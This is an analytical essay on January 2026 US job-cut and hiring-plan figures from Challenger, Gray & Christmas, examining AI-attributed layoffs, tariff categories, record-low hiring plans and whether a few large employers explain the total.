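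The category also covers several kinds of cut. Constantz reported that the firm included jobs whose tasks AI had taken over and jobs that companies cut to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, cut staff to make room for employees with AI skills. The homework-help company Chegg cut jobs after AI products took business from it, which is closer to losing customers to a competitor than to automating work. In January, the category probably included cuts tied to Dow's automation plans and to Pinterest's shift of resources toward AI products.

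Employers' reasons for mentioning AI may have changed as well. In 2024, Andy Challenger thought companies were avoiding the subject because of the headlines it brought. In February 2026, he said the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". If he was right both times, part of the increase in cuts attributed to AI since 2024 comes from employers being more willing to cite it.

### "Technological Update (possibly AI)"

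In 2025 the firm attributed another 20,219 cuts to "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Adding these to the AI total raises it to 75,055, or about 8% of that year's cuts excluding those attributed to DOGE actions, slightly more than AI's share in January 2026.

Nearly all of these cuts came from one or a few entries that the firm evidently moved from restructuring to technological updates. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) listed 67,627 restructuring cuts since the start of that year. Another 14,388 in May should have brought the total to 82,015. The firm's *Challenger Report May 2025* (2025) instead gave 62,015, exactly 20,000 fewer, and listed exactly 20,000 cuts under technological updates, none of them from May.

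They were probably UPS's cuts. In April 2025, UPS announced that it would cut 20,000 jobs and close 73 facilities. Fortune reported that the company linked the plan to its loss of Amazon volume and also intended to increase automation. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 22,050 warehousing cuts that month, and it listed UPS under warehousing in October. No published breakdown confirms the match, but the size, month and industry all fit. If it is correct, Challenger filed UPS's cuts under three different reasons in less than a year: technological update, cost-cutting and contract loss.

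Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) attributed 20,000 cuts to technological updates and only 75 explicitly to AI, adding that many companies "categorize related changes more broadly". Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that employers were using the term "technological update" more often than they had over the past decade, and that he suspected some of those cuts were due to AI. He may have been right about how employers used the term. But if one plan to shrink and automate a parcel network supplied all 20,000 cuts, the figure is poor evidence for the widely repeated claim that many employers were disguising AI layoffs.

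The firm added only 219 cuts to the category in July 2025 and none in the rest of the year or in January 2026. It added 1,353 in February, and by its March report had renamed the category "Technological Update (automation)". By July 2026 the firm had restored the words "possibly AI" and used the category for the nursing jobs at Montefiore.

### Why tariffs hardly appear

Employers cited tariffs for only 294 of January's cuts, although companies had complained about them for much of the previous year. Reports from Challenger, Gray & Christmas suggest that most of the effect of tariffs is counted in other categories. In its April 2025 release, the firm named "trade difficulties" as one of the pressures behind the 95,348 cuts it had filed under market and economic conditions so far that year. It had filed just 1,413 under tariffs.

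The same gap appeared in May 2025, when Andy Challenger listed tariffs first among the pressures on companies' workforces but his firm attributed only 684 of that month's 93,816 cuts to tariffs.

Tariffs usually lead to job cuts indirectly. An importer pays more for its goods and either accepts a lower profit or raises prices and sells less. If it then cuts jobs, its managers may cite costs, weak sales or uncertainty, which the firm that tracks job cuts records under categories other than tariffs. In July 2025, for example, the firm described retailers as suffering from tariffs, inflation and economic uncertainty together. Carmakers announced 4,975 cuts that month, but they mainly cited tariffs.

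The tariff count therefore includes only employers who blamed tariffs clearly enough for the firm to choose that reason over the others, so it is a minimum and probably well below the true figure. It stayed at 294 through March 2026, but CBS News (2026) reported after the April release that Andy Challenger still considered the president's changing tariff policy one of the causes of layoffs.

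## The record-low January hiring plans

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 5,306 planned hires in January, about one for every 20 announced job cuts. The total was a record low for January by a very small margin, and the series covers so little of US hiring that a low month is poor evidence about how many people found work.

### What the figure counts

A hiring plan is the number of jobs an employer publicly says it will fill. Companies usually publish one for a specific reason, such as opening a factory or needing thousands of warehouse workers before Christmas. A dental practice that replaces its receptionist doesn't announce it, so the firm that tracks these plans never counts that job.

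Most hires are replacements of this sort. US employers hired 5.4 million people in October 2026, equal to 3.4% of all jobs, according to *10月就业市场低聘低裁格局延续 招聘人数小幅下滑* (2026), a summary of the JOLTS data by the Chinese financial site 中财网. In the same month 2.1% of workers quit and employers laid off another 1%, so roughly nine in ten hires only made up for departures.

At October's pace, the 5,306 planned hires equal about 0.1% of a month's hiring, or the number of people US employers hire in 45 minutes, averaged around the clock. Even if employers had hired a million fewer people in January than in October, the announced plans would have equaled only 0.12% of hires.

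The count of job cuts is also incomplete, but much less so. A layoff rate of 1% means about 1.6 million layoffs a month, and January's announced cuts equal about 7% of that. Subtracting planned hires from announced cuts therefore doesn't measure net job losses. In October 2026 employers announced about ten planned hires for every cut, but the official number of hires fell from 5.5 million to 5.4 million.

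### A record by 70 jobs

The previous January low was 5,376, only 70 more than in 2026. One more small factory announcement would have prevented the record.

The text of the January release dates the previous low to 2023, but the firm's table puts it in January 2024 and lists 32,764 planned hires for January 2023. The table is almost certainly right, since the same figures appear in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Announced January hiring averaged about 70,900 from 2017 to 2022. It fell 84% between 2023 and 2024 and has barely changed since.

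The published monthly table starts in 2017, so it can't confirm the record against the first eight Januaries in the series.

| Month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,376 | 6,089 | 5,306 |
| February | 10,317 | 34,580 | 12,755 |
| March | 21,102 | 13,198 | 32,826 |
| April | 9,802 | 16,191 | 10,049 |
| May | 4,236 | 9,683 | 19,536 |
| June | 19,087 | 3,191 | 10,933 |
| July | 3,676 | 3,200 | 16,095 |
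| August | 6,101 | 1,494 | 12,325 |
| September | 403,893 | 117,313 | 90,787 |
| October | 266,743 | 283,138 | about 444,700 |
| November | 11,621 | 9,074 | 22,884 |
| December | 7,999 | 10,496 | |

The October 2026 figure is calculated here from the firm's running total.

Hiring plans in January 2026 were a record low only for the month of January. Employers announced fewer hires in six other months after November 2023, including June, July and August 2025. The August 2025 total was 1,494, less than a third of the January 2026 total. It was the lowest for any August since tracking began, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025), and CME Group (2025) described it as the lowest for any month in the series.

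Insurance companies announced 2,500 of the 5,306 planned hires, or 47%. Such a round number probably comes from a single employer. Makers of industrial goods followed with 779, then energy companies with 430, consumer products companies with 415 and governments with 400. Seventeen of the 30 industries in the firm's table, including technology, retail, finance and transportation, had no announced hiring plans, though employers in those industries would still have hired people that month.

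In January 2025, technology and automotive companies announced 4,580 of the 6,089 planned hires. In January 2026, they announced 18. The drop was mostly a matter of timing. Automotive companies had announced 12,258 hires by the end of May, more than any other industry, and technology companies announced 11,250 in May alone, as Blumenfeld reported.

### Why the holidays dominate the series

Employers planned 507,647 hires in 2025, with 79% of them (400,451) announced in September and October and 1% in January. In early fall, retailers, warehouses and delivery companies announce how many temporary workers they want for the holidays. Planned hires rose 78-fold between August and September 2025 and had fallen back to 9,074 by November. The firm doesn't seasonally adjust this series either.

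Amazon alone can account for half of a year's announced hiring plans. In October 2025 it said it would hire 250,000 full-time, part-time and seasonal workers for the holidays (D'Innocenzio, 2025, *Holiday hiring forecast to fall to 16-year low*). These workers must have been counted under technology, because no other industry's total for the year is large enough to include them. Technology's total for 2025 was 258,599 planned hires, which would make about 97% of them Amazon's holiday workers.

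Because a few employers account for so much of the total, their choices about whether to announce hiring plans can change it even when their hiring doesn't change. Announced hiring plans in 2025 were the lowest since 2010 and 34% below 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Most of the drop came in September, when the firm counted 100,800 seasonal hiring plans, compared with 401,850 by the same point in 2024, according to its *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025).

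Some of that decline was real. D'Innocenzio reported that retailers were reducing or delaying seasonal hiring because of uncertainty over tariffs and the economy. But Target and Kohl's, which presumably still hired for the holidays, declined to publish their plans in 2025 after doing so in earlier years, according to Modern Retail (2025).

UPS is probably a larger omission. It wanted 100,000 seasonal workers for the 2026 holidays, about 9% fewer than in 2025, according to KSL's *UPS to cut holiday hiring for second straight year* (2026). That implies about 110,000 in 2025, yet the firm's count for that year included only 353 planned hires in transportation. Technology had fewer than 9,000 besides Amazon's. Retail had 112,873, but 32,000 of those were at Bath & Body Works, which leaves too few to include UPS's. The count evidently left them out, most likely because UPS didn't publish a number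 that fall.

If the firm had counted UPS, the 2025 total would have been about 618,000, and the fall from 2024 would have been 20% instead of 34%.

### From January to November 2026

Employers announced less than half as many planned hires in January and February as in the same two months of 2025. February's 12,755 were down 63% from a year earlier. March made up nearly all of the difference, and by the end of May employers had announced 80,472 hires for the year, compared with 79,741 a year earlier. Blumenfeld noted that this was still very low by pre-pandemic standards. It was 63% below the total for the same months of 2018, the weakest of the three pre-pandemic years for which the firm publishes monthly figures.

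The gap over 2025 then widened to 10% in June, 25% in July and 37% in August. Nearly all of it came from the summer months, because announced hiring had almost stopped in the summer of 2025. Employers planned 39,353 hires from June to August 2026, up from 7,885 in the same months of 2025. In the first five months of 2026, they had planned only 731 more hires than a year earlier.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas quoted Andy Challenger as saying of the July figures that "hiring has also increased over last year by 25%", and that AI was therefore shifting the labor market but not dismantling it. He may be right about AI, but the 25% increase was in planned hires, not actual hiring. It amounted to about 21,400 jobs over seven months, or 0.4% of the number of people employers hire in one month. Payrolls shrank by 23,000 that July, as Barth (2026) pointed out in *Hiring rebounds in July, but AI and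 economic uncertainty reshape demand*.

He was more careful a month later, in the August release. He said that manufacturing industries accounted for 46% of the plans, that employers didn't appear to be filling the positions quickly, and that they might struggle to find workers with the right skills. Plans to staff a factory can take years to turn into jobs, so even an accurate count of them would be a poor guide to hiring in the month they're announced.

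*美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026) reported that employers announced 90,787 hires in September, 23% fewer than a year earlier and the fewest for any September since 2011. Its headline called this a fifteen-year low. Andy Challenger said companies were waiting, and listed energy costs, the war in Iran, rising interest rates and health care costs among their worries. CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) covered the same release but instead led with hiring plans being up 3% for the year.

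Both figures were correct but looked out of date a month later. On 20 October, Amazon announced more than 300,000 holiday jobs, its first increase in three years (Compton, 2026, *Amazon to hire more than 300,000 US workers for holiday shopping rush*). The increase for the year rose from 3% to 34%.

Employers announced 678,188 hires from January through November 2026, up 36% from the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). About 487,400 were seasonal. The total was 11% lower than in the same months of 2024.

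The table below splits the increase into its main parts, assuming that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted Amazon's and UPS's 2026 announcements in full and classified them as seasonal. The seasonal figures for 2025 run only through October, when the firm put the total at 372,520, but employers announce few seasonal hiring plans after that.

| Planned hires | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
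|---|---|---|
| Amazon, holiday | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| UPS, holiday | 0 | 100,000 |
| Other employers, seasonal | 122,500 | 87,400 |
| All non-seasonal jobs | 124,600 | 190,800 |
| Total | 497,151 | 678,188 |

Amazon and UPS account for 150,000 of the 181,000 additional planned hires. UPS's share is misleading because it added 100,000 to the count even though the company planned to hire fewer people than the year before. Other employers announced about 29% fewer seasonal jobs, which could mean weaker demand for holiday workers, more secrecy about hiring plans, or both. *Holiday hiring looks different this year. Here's why* (Moore, 2026) described retailers as pulling back on large hiring announcements.

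Non-seasonal hiring plans rose by about 53%, which is the best evidence in the series that employers became more willing to expand during 2026. But the increase was only about 6,000 jobs a month, while employers hire more than five million people a month. In November, payrolls fell even though planned hires were two and a half times as high as a year earlier.

### What January could signal

January hiring plans have been a poor guide even to the full year's hiring plans. From 2018 to 2026, counting 2026 through November, the two totals moved in the same direction in four years and in opposite directions in five. In 2025, planned hires rose 13% in January but fell 34% for the year. In 2026, they fell 13% in January, but the total through November rose 36%.

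Hiring plans can also rise when the labor market is collapsing, so a high total does not always mean that employers are doing well. The highest annual total since 2017 was in 2020, when employers planned 3,190,862 hires. The highest month that year before autumn was March, when the pandemic began to shut down much of the economy. Grocers and delivery companies were presumably recruiting as other businesses closed.

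The January 2026 low suggests that few large employers chose that month to announce an expansion. Just as few did so in the previous two Januaries, so this can't explain why job cuts were so much higher in 2026. The low is also weak evidence that employers had turned pessimistic over the winter, especially as December's 10,496 planned hires were the most for that month since 2022. Planned hires fell by 5,190 from December to January, about twice the number in the one insurance entry.

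## The view that employers expected a weak economy

In the release from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger said that first-quarter job cuts are generally high, but that this total was high even for January. Because employers had made most of the plans at the end of 2025, he concluded that they were "less-than-optimistic about the outlook for 2026".

This view is plausible because large companies need time to choose which positions to cut and to budget for severance, and many do this while they set the next year's budget. That budget depends on a sales forecast, and a company that expects to sell less will want fewer people. Cutting jobs is also expensive and hard to reverse, so job cuts may be better evidence of what managers expect than their survey answers are. Official data are consistent with this view, since job openings fell by 15% between September and December 2025, when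 employers would have been planning these cuts.

### Who else saw pessimism

Several economists saw similar caution in other labor data released that week. In *The job market was already 'slim pickings.'*, Wallace (2026) quoted Elizabeth Renter of the personal finance company NerdWallet, who thought the drop in job openings "could indicate employer uncertainty about the new year". Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, wrote that "the hiring recession isn't going to end anytime soon". She said tariffs and immigration policy had held back hiring plans and companies were spending on AI instead.

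Nicole Bachaud of the job site ZipRecruiter told HR Dive (2026) that businesses were avoiding aggressive expansion because of policy changes, tariffs and geopolitics. Cory Stahle of Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, was worried that a "widening range of companies" was announcing layoffs. He thought this could mean a breaking point was "uncomfortably close".

Union leaders and Democratic politicians used stronger language. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quoted Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, calling the figures "the worst job numbers since the Great Recession". She also wrote that layoffs were up more than 300% since January 2024. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024) lists 82,307 cuts for that month, so the increase was 32%. She may have been comparing January 2026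 with December 2025, when the total was about a third as large.

The economist Mohamed El-Erian called the report "sobering" because companies were cutting jobs while the economy was growing at about 4%. He worried that employment was decoupling from growth. If he was right, employers could cut jobs without expecting a weak economy.

### The "no-hire, no-fire" labor market

The January total alarmed people partly because low layoffs had been the main strength of a weak labor market. Employers added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in 2025, down from 168,000 in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in EconomicGreenfield's *The January 2026 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2026). Yet unemployment rose only from 4.1% to 4.4% over the year, because companies laid off few workers.

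Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called this a "low firing, low hiring environment" at a press conference in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Others called it "low-hire, low-fire" or "no-hire, no-fire". Powell said companies had slowed their hiring "because they want to see how this all shakes out", according to the Washington Examiner's *Economy enters ‘low-fire, low-hire’ stage* (2025). He also said the supply of workers was slowing along with demand for them, Calculated Risk's *Fed Chair Powell* (2025) reported. That helps explain why weak job growth didn't raise unemployment faster.

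Workers also contributed to the standstill. Few companies were hiring, so people stayed in their jobs, which left fewer positions to fill.

Powell warned that layoffs could quickly push up unemployment because hiring was so low, according to the news flashes collected in Metals Mine's *Powell* (2025). People who lose their jobs when hiring is weak take longer to find new ones, so the newly unemployed add to those still looking for work.

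In December 2025, employers hired 5.293 million people and 5.251 million left their jobs, a difference of only 42,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). A rise in layoffs of less than 3% would have eliminated that difference. The job cuts announced in January were more than twice as large as the difference, although employers meant to spread them over many months and some were probably abroad.

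By late October, according to Fortune (2025), Powell was saying that job creation was "pretty close to zero" after correcting for overcounting, and that a significant number of companies had announced layoffs or hiring freezes. In *January Layoffs Hit Their Highest Level in 17 Years*, Small (2026) suggested, based on the January total, that the "no-hire, no-fire" era might be ending. Employers still weren't hiring much, but it was unclear whether they had started firing.

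### The labor data available on 5 February

Job openings were the best official evidence for the pessimistic view. They fell by 386,000 in December to 6.542 million, the fewest since September 2020, according to Reuters' *US job openings drop to more than five-year low in December* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its November figure by 218,000. Professional and business services, retail, and finance and insurance together lost 572,000 openings, while some other industries gained some. Indeed Hiring Lab calculated that there were almost a million more unemployed people than openings, the widest gap since 2017 outside the pandemic.

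The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a position as open only if the employer is recruiting from outside and the job could start within 30 days, so the openings that Renter described as forward-looking cover only the near term. A low figure for the end of December therefore shows that employers wanted few new people in January, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of 2026. The figure was also preliminary. The bureau later raised it to 6.6 million and reported 6.9 million for January, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

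The same release showed no general rise in layoffs. Employers laid off 1.8 million people in December, and the layoff rate stayed at 1.1%. Layoffs did rise by 103,000 in transportation, warehousing and utilities.

The payroll company ADP (2026) estimated that private employers added 22,000 jobs in January and 398,000 in all of 2025, about half as many as in 2024. Haver Analytics' *U.S. ADP Private Employment Edged Up in January* (2026) noted that education and health services added 74,000 jobs in January. All other private employers combined must have cut about 52,000. This loss supports the pessimists, but health care was still growing in the month its employers announced their largest cuts since 2020.

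Data on new unemployment claims released the same morning seemed to confirm the bad news. Initial claims rose by 22,000 to 231,000 in the week ending 31 January, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). Economists had forecast 212,000.

The weather is a more likely cause of the rise in jobless claims than the announced cuts. Reuters pointed out in *US weekly jobless claims increase more than expected* (2026) that heavy snow and extreme cold covered much of the country that week and could have put some people temporarily out of work. Batten's *U.S. Initial Unemployment Claims Surged in Latest Week* named Winter Storm Fern as a possible cause. Before seasonal adjustment, Pennsylvania, New York, Missouri, New Jersey and Illinois accounted for 79% of the net increase. Claims in Georgia, where UPS is based, fell slightly. Two weeks later, national claims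 had fallen to 206,000, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) for mid-February.

The timing of most of January's largest plans also meant that hardly any of the workers could have filed an unemployment claim by January 31. Most of the affected US employees at Amazon still had about 90 days to find another role, and UPS was spreading its cuts over the year.

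Claims earlier in January had been close to a two-year low, but that wasn't especially reassuring either. Samuel Tombs of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics told Wallace that employers had hired fewer temporary workers for the holidays, so they had fewer to let go. Seasonal adjustment allows for the usual number of these layoffs, so the adjusted figure looks low when there are fewer of them. Even with the storm week included, weekly claims averaged 212,250 over the latest four weeks, slightly fewer than a year earlier.

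Revelio Labs, a private data company, found that the number of workers who received layoff notices rose 64% from December to January, according to CBS News. This suggests that the Challenger total reflected actual layoffs, not just publicity, though the comparison starts from December, when few companies like to announce cuts.

### What executives told surveys

Surveys of executives are more direct evidence of what employers expected. The Conference Board, a research group, surveyed 130 chief executives between 22 September and 6 October 2025, when companies were presumably starting to plan for the new year. According to Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Ticked Down to Further Below Neutral in Q4* (2025), the confidence index stood at 48; a reading below 50 means that negative answers outnumber positive ones. Of the chief executives, 64% expected a mild slowdown over the next 12 to 18 months,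 and 4% expected a recession.

This is probably the best evidence for Challenger's reading. Most of these executives expected the economy to weaken somewhat, and they said so before the cuts.

Executives also reported pressures that could lead to cuts. Human resources chiefs surveyed in November mentioned volatile markets, trade tensions and unpredictable federal policy. *CHRO Economic Outlook* (2025), published by their professional association, SHRM, reported these answers and described the chiefs' mood as "cautious restraint". The Business Roundtable, a lobby group of large-company chief executives, asked its members about their greatest cost pressure, and 31% named labor, 15% materials, 15% health care and 12% supply chains. Tariffs can raise both material and supply chain costs.

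The Roundtable's survey ran from 21 November to 5 December, close to when companies would have settled their January plans. Axios reported that about a quarter of the chief executives planned to add staff over the next six months and 35% planned to cut staff. A year earlier, 38% had planned to add staff and 21% had planned to cut.

But most of the same executives expected their sales to grow. Business Roundtable's *CEO Economic Outlook Index* (2025) calculates each index by subtracting the percentage of executives who expect a decrease from the percentage who expect an increase, then adding 50. The hiring index was 41, so executives who planned reductions outnumbered those who planned increases by nine points. The investment index was 79 and the sales index was 120, so executives who expected increases outnumbered those who expected decreases by 29 points for investment and 70 points for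 sales. Axios' *CEO sentiment improves despite gloomy hiring outlook* (2025) pointed out that executives aren't asked to adjust their answers for inflation, so some of the sales growth could come from higher prices. Even so, companies preparing for a slump don't usually plan to invest more.

Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's chief executive, attributed the weak hiring plans to an uncertain economy in which AI was raising investment and productivity and tariffs were raising costs. A company facing these conditions might want fewer workers even if it expected to sell more.

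The accounting bodies AICPA and CIMA surveyed other executives for *Economic Optimism Edges Down and Company Outlook Improves* (2025). The share who were optimistic about the US economy fell from 34% to 28%, but the share who were optimistic about their own company rose from 37% to 41%. A company's own prospects should matter more than the national outlook when it decides how many people to employ.

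The Conference Board repeated its survey from 3 to 16 February 2026, starting two days before the January report came out. The confidence index had jumped to 59, according to Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1* (2026). The two releases together cover three quarters:

| Share of chief executives | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting the economy to worsen within six months | 30% | 38% | 13% |
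| Expecting it to improve | 30% | 24% | 43% |
| Planning to shrink their workforce within 12 months | 34% | 29% | 27% |
| Planning to expand it | 27% | 32% | 31% |

The first and third rows don't rise and fall together, as they should if pessimism about the economy were driving job cuts. Executives became gloomier in the fourth quarter, but fewer of them planned to cut staff. By February the share who expected the economy to worsen had fallen by two-thirds, while the share planning cuts had barely changed. The samples are small, and the survey counts companies rather than jobs, so a few very large layoff plans could follow a different pattern. Still, this is fairly strong evidence against inferring executives' economic outlook from their job cuts.

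In the February survey, 71% of the chief executives also said that tariffs had raised their costs. Many companies had a reason to save money, whatever they expected of the economy.

### Testing the inference

Challenger's point about timing applies to every January. Employers also planned many of the 49,795 cuts of January 2025 at the end of the year before. That total was low, yet employers had announced 1.2 million cuts by December. Only the size of the 2026 total could be a sign of unusual pessimism.

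High job cuts in January seem to be a poor predictor of a weak economy that year. By January 2024, the two highest January totals since 2009 were those of 2023 and 2024. The economy grew by 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024, according to the University of Arizona (2026). Employers may have been pessimistic in those years and wrong, so this doesn't refute Challenger's claim about their mood.

A shared fear of a weak economy should also raise cuts in most industries, particularly those that depend on consumers' spending and borrowing. From January 2025 to January 2026, announced cuts rose in 16 of the firm's 30 industries, stayed at zero in the legal industry, and fell in 13, including retail, finance, cars, food and warehousing. This also counts against Stahle's worry about a widening range of companies, at least in January.

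The explanations for the largest plans don't mention an expected downturn either. UPS had agreed a year earlier to give up much of its Amazon work because much of it lost money. Challenger himself blamed over-hiring and excess layers of management at Amazon, and his explanation for the health care cuts doesn't suggest that hospitals expected fewer patients. Dow fits his view much better, because it expected weak demand to continue.

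Employers cited market and economic conditions for 28,392 cuts, but that category covers both conditions that have already hurt a company and conditions it fears. It could include cuts by a manufacturer that lost orders in 2025 and by a retailer that expected to lose customers in 2026. Only the retailer's cuts would support Challenger's claim about expectations.

Someone who agrees with Challenger could reply that companies seldom announce their fears, because an executive who tells investors about "removing layers" sounds more in control than one who admits to expecting poor sales. A company that expected a boom might also have moved the workers it no longer needed to other jobs, as UPS might have done if it had expected enough new parcels to replace Amazon's. This reply may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any stated reason could then conceal pessimism. It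 also doesn't explain why the Roundtable's members predicted higher sales.

"Less-than-optimistic" is a mild phrase, and Challenger didn't predict a recession. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights nonprofit, told CBS News that the layoffs were "concerning" but not a sign of broader economic malaise. He pointed to the construction boom in data centers. The Federal Reserve had said on 28 January that the economy was expanding at a "solid pace".

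### What forecasters expected

Professional forecasters were moderately optimistic about 2026, and most became more so over the winter. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) gave a median growth forecast of 1.8%. In December, the bank's *Forecasters Project Steady Rates of Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2025), which reports a separate survey, put growth at about 2% in both halves of 2026. The Wall Street Journal's January survey, summarized in Econbrowser's *WSJ Economic Survey*, and the New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026) both forecast about 2.2%.

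| Forecasters | Growth in 2026 | Risk of a downturn |
|---|---|---|
| 33 professional forecasters, late 2025 | 1.8% | 24% to 26% chance that output would shrink in any given quarter |
| Wall Street Journal economists, January | 2.2% | 27% chance of recession within 12 months |
| 60 banks, investors and other firms, mid-January | 2.2% | 3% chance of no growth over the year as a whole |
| S&P Global, January | 2.3% | No recession in its main forecast, 20% weight on a pessimistic scenario |

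The risks in the table differ widely because the questions differ. An economy can shrink for a quarter or two and still end the year larger than it began. In October, economists surveyed by the Journal had put the chance of recession at 33%, and only two of the 74 surveyed in January predicted two or more consecutive quarters of falling output.

Others were more confident. Goldman Sachs expected faster growth than most forecasters did, according to Semafor's *Analysts paint bright picture for US economy in 2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) credited AI investment with improving US prospects.

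The chief executives who in early October expected a mild slowdown were somewhat more pessimistic than these forecasts. By February most of that pessimism had faded.

The forecasters were much less optimistic about jobs than about economic growth. Between the Philadelphia Fed's two surveys in the second half of 2025, the median forecast for growth in 2026 rose from 1.6% to 1.8%, while the forecast for job growth fell from 86,200 a month to 55,200. In the next survey, the *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), expected growth rose to 2.5% and expected job gains fell to 48,500 a month.

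The forecasters expected roughly what the Business Roundtable's members did, an economy that would keep growing without adding many workers. If Challenger meant employment when he called employers "less-than-optimistic about the outlook", he was probably right, and most forecasters agreed with him. The evidence from that winter is mostly against the other reading, that employers were cutting jobs because they expected a weak economy.

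## The view that a few large companies explain the total

JPMorgan disputed the comparison with 2009, saying in a note reported by NBC News that January 2026 looked more like other recent Januaries. News coverage also pointed out that a handful of companies accounted for much of the total. If both points hold, the January figure mostly reflects cuts at UPS and Amazon and has little bearing on other employers.

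### Taking out the largest plans

UPS, Amazon and Dow announced about 50,500 cuts, or 47% of the total. UPS and Amazon alone accounted for 42%. Semafor's *US layoffs in January hit highest monthly record since 2009* (2026) attributed more than 40% of the cuts "directly or indirectly" to Amazon, presumably by counting UPS's cuts as a result of losing Amazon parcels. UPS chose to give up those parcels, so Amazon's own share is closer to 15%.

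Without UPS and Amazon, the total would have been 62,435 cuts, 25% more than in January 2025 instead of 118% more. Without Dow as well, the increase would have been 16%.

This subtraction is unfair because it removes the largest plans from 2026 but leaves them in for 2025, which makes the increase look too small. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025) names no companies, so an exact correction isn't possible, but the release does put some limits on its size.

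In January 2025, the industries with the most cuts were technology, with 7,488, and retail, with 6,419. Even if one company had made all the cuts in each industry, the two largest plans would have totaled 13,907. Nebraska's total rose from 13 cuts in January 2024 to 4,150 in January 2025, apparently because of a single employer. Removing the UPS and Amazon cuts from January 2026, and between 4,150 and 13,907 cuts from January 2025, leaves an increase of 37% to 74%. The lower end is more likely, since one company seldom makes all of an industry's cuts. UPS and Amazon therefore explain a large part of the 118% increase, but not all of it.

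The same problem affects the comparison by industry. Outside transportation, technology, health care and chemicals, announced cuts fell by 9%, but those four industries cut the most in 2026. In January 2025, the top four were technology, retail, services and cars. Outside each year's own top four, cuts rose by 25%, from 26,409 to 33,093.

As CME Group noted, all but one industry announced some cuts. Industries outside the top five announced 29,458, or 27% of the total. Some of the coverage exaggerated the concentration. Wallace wrote that the cuts were limited to five industries, probably because the firm's summary table lists only the top five.

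### A possible fourth large entry

The count may include another plan almost as large as Amazon's, which would explain Michigan's unusual total. One candidate is Trinity Health, a hospital system based in Livonia, Michigan. In January, Trinity laid off 10.5% of its revenue cycle staff, who handle billing and payments, and outsourced their work, according to Healthcare Dive.

A cut of that kind should be far too small to affect these totals much, but 10.5% of Trinity's entire workforce would be about 14,000 people. Trinity employs 133,000 people in 23 states, Healthcare Dive reported later in the year. Subtracting 14,000 from the health care total leaves about 3,100 cuts, close to the 2,876 of a year earlier. Subtracting it from Michigan's total leaves about 5,700, and Dow accounts for 4,500 of those.

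Challenger, Gray & Christmas may have applied a percentage for one department to the whole company. This is a guess from arithmetic, and no published breakdown confirms it. A real plan at some other employer could have produced the same figures. If the guess is right, the true January total was about 95,000, and January 2026 was not the highest January since 2009.

### How much of a record it was

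The January 2026 total exceeded the previous January high since 2009 by only 5,492 cuts, or 5%. That high was 102,943 in January 2023, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2023) also described as the highest January total since 2009. A year later the firm made the same comparison for its count of 82,307 cuts, "with the exception of last January's total". So in three of its four January releases from 2023 to 2026, the firm compared the month with 2009.

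The comparison with 2009 is weak because no January total between 2009 and 2026 came close to the 2009 figure. Any total from 102,944 to 241,748 would have been the highest for January since 2009. If UPS had announced up to 24,000 job cuts instead of up to 30,000, the 2026 total would have fallen below that range.

Employers announced 153,074 cuts in October 2025, more than in January, and more than 1.2 million in the second quarter of 2020. Semafor was therefore wrong to call January the worst month since 2009 in its headline.

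| January | Announced cuts | Change from a year earlier | Change from December | Cuts outside the three largest industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 241,749 | +222% | +45% | 133,368 |
| 2023 | 102,943 | +440% | +136% | 37,511 |
| 2024 | 82,307 | −20% | +136% | 36,607 |
| 2025 | 49,795 | −40% | +28% | 30,958 |
| 2026 | 108,435 | +118% | +205% | 37,794 |

The last column, calculated here from the firm's industry figures, is good evidence for JPMorgan's view. Without the three industries that cut the most jobs each January, the totals for 2023, 2024 and 2026 are within about 1,200 of one another. January 2025 is lower, and January 2009 is more than three times as high.

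The close match depends on health care, which had the third-most announced cuts of any industry in January 2026. Removing only the top two industries from each January leaves the 2026 total 14% above 2023's and 27% above 2024's. That comparison is better if hospitals in general were cutting more jobs, but the one in the table is better if a single plan or mistake produced most of the health care total.

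Job cuts were also concentrated in earlier Januaries. Technology companies announced 41% of the cuts in January 2023, and CME Group (2024) noted that finance and technology announced nearly half of those in January 2024. UPS announced 12,000 cuts that month too, according to *US job cuts more than double in January*, a Reuters story reprinted by Hellenic Shipping News. Challenger, Gray & Christmas apparently left them out of its January 2024 count, because its release ranked retail third among industries with only 5,364 cuts. Including them would raise the January 2024 total to about 94,300, and the January 2026 total would then be 15% higher instead of 32%.

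### The distance from 2009

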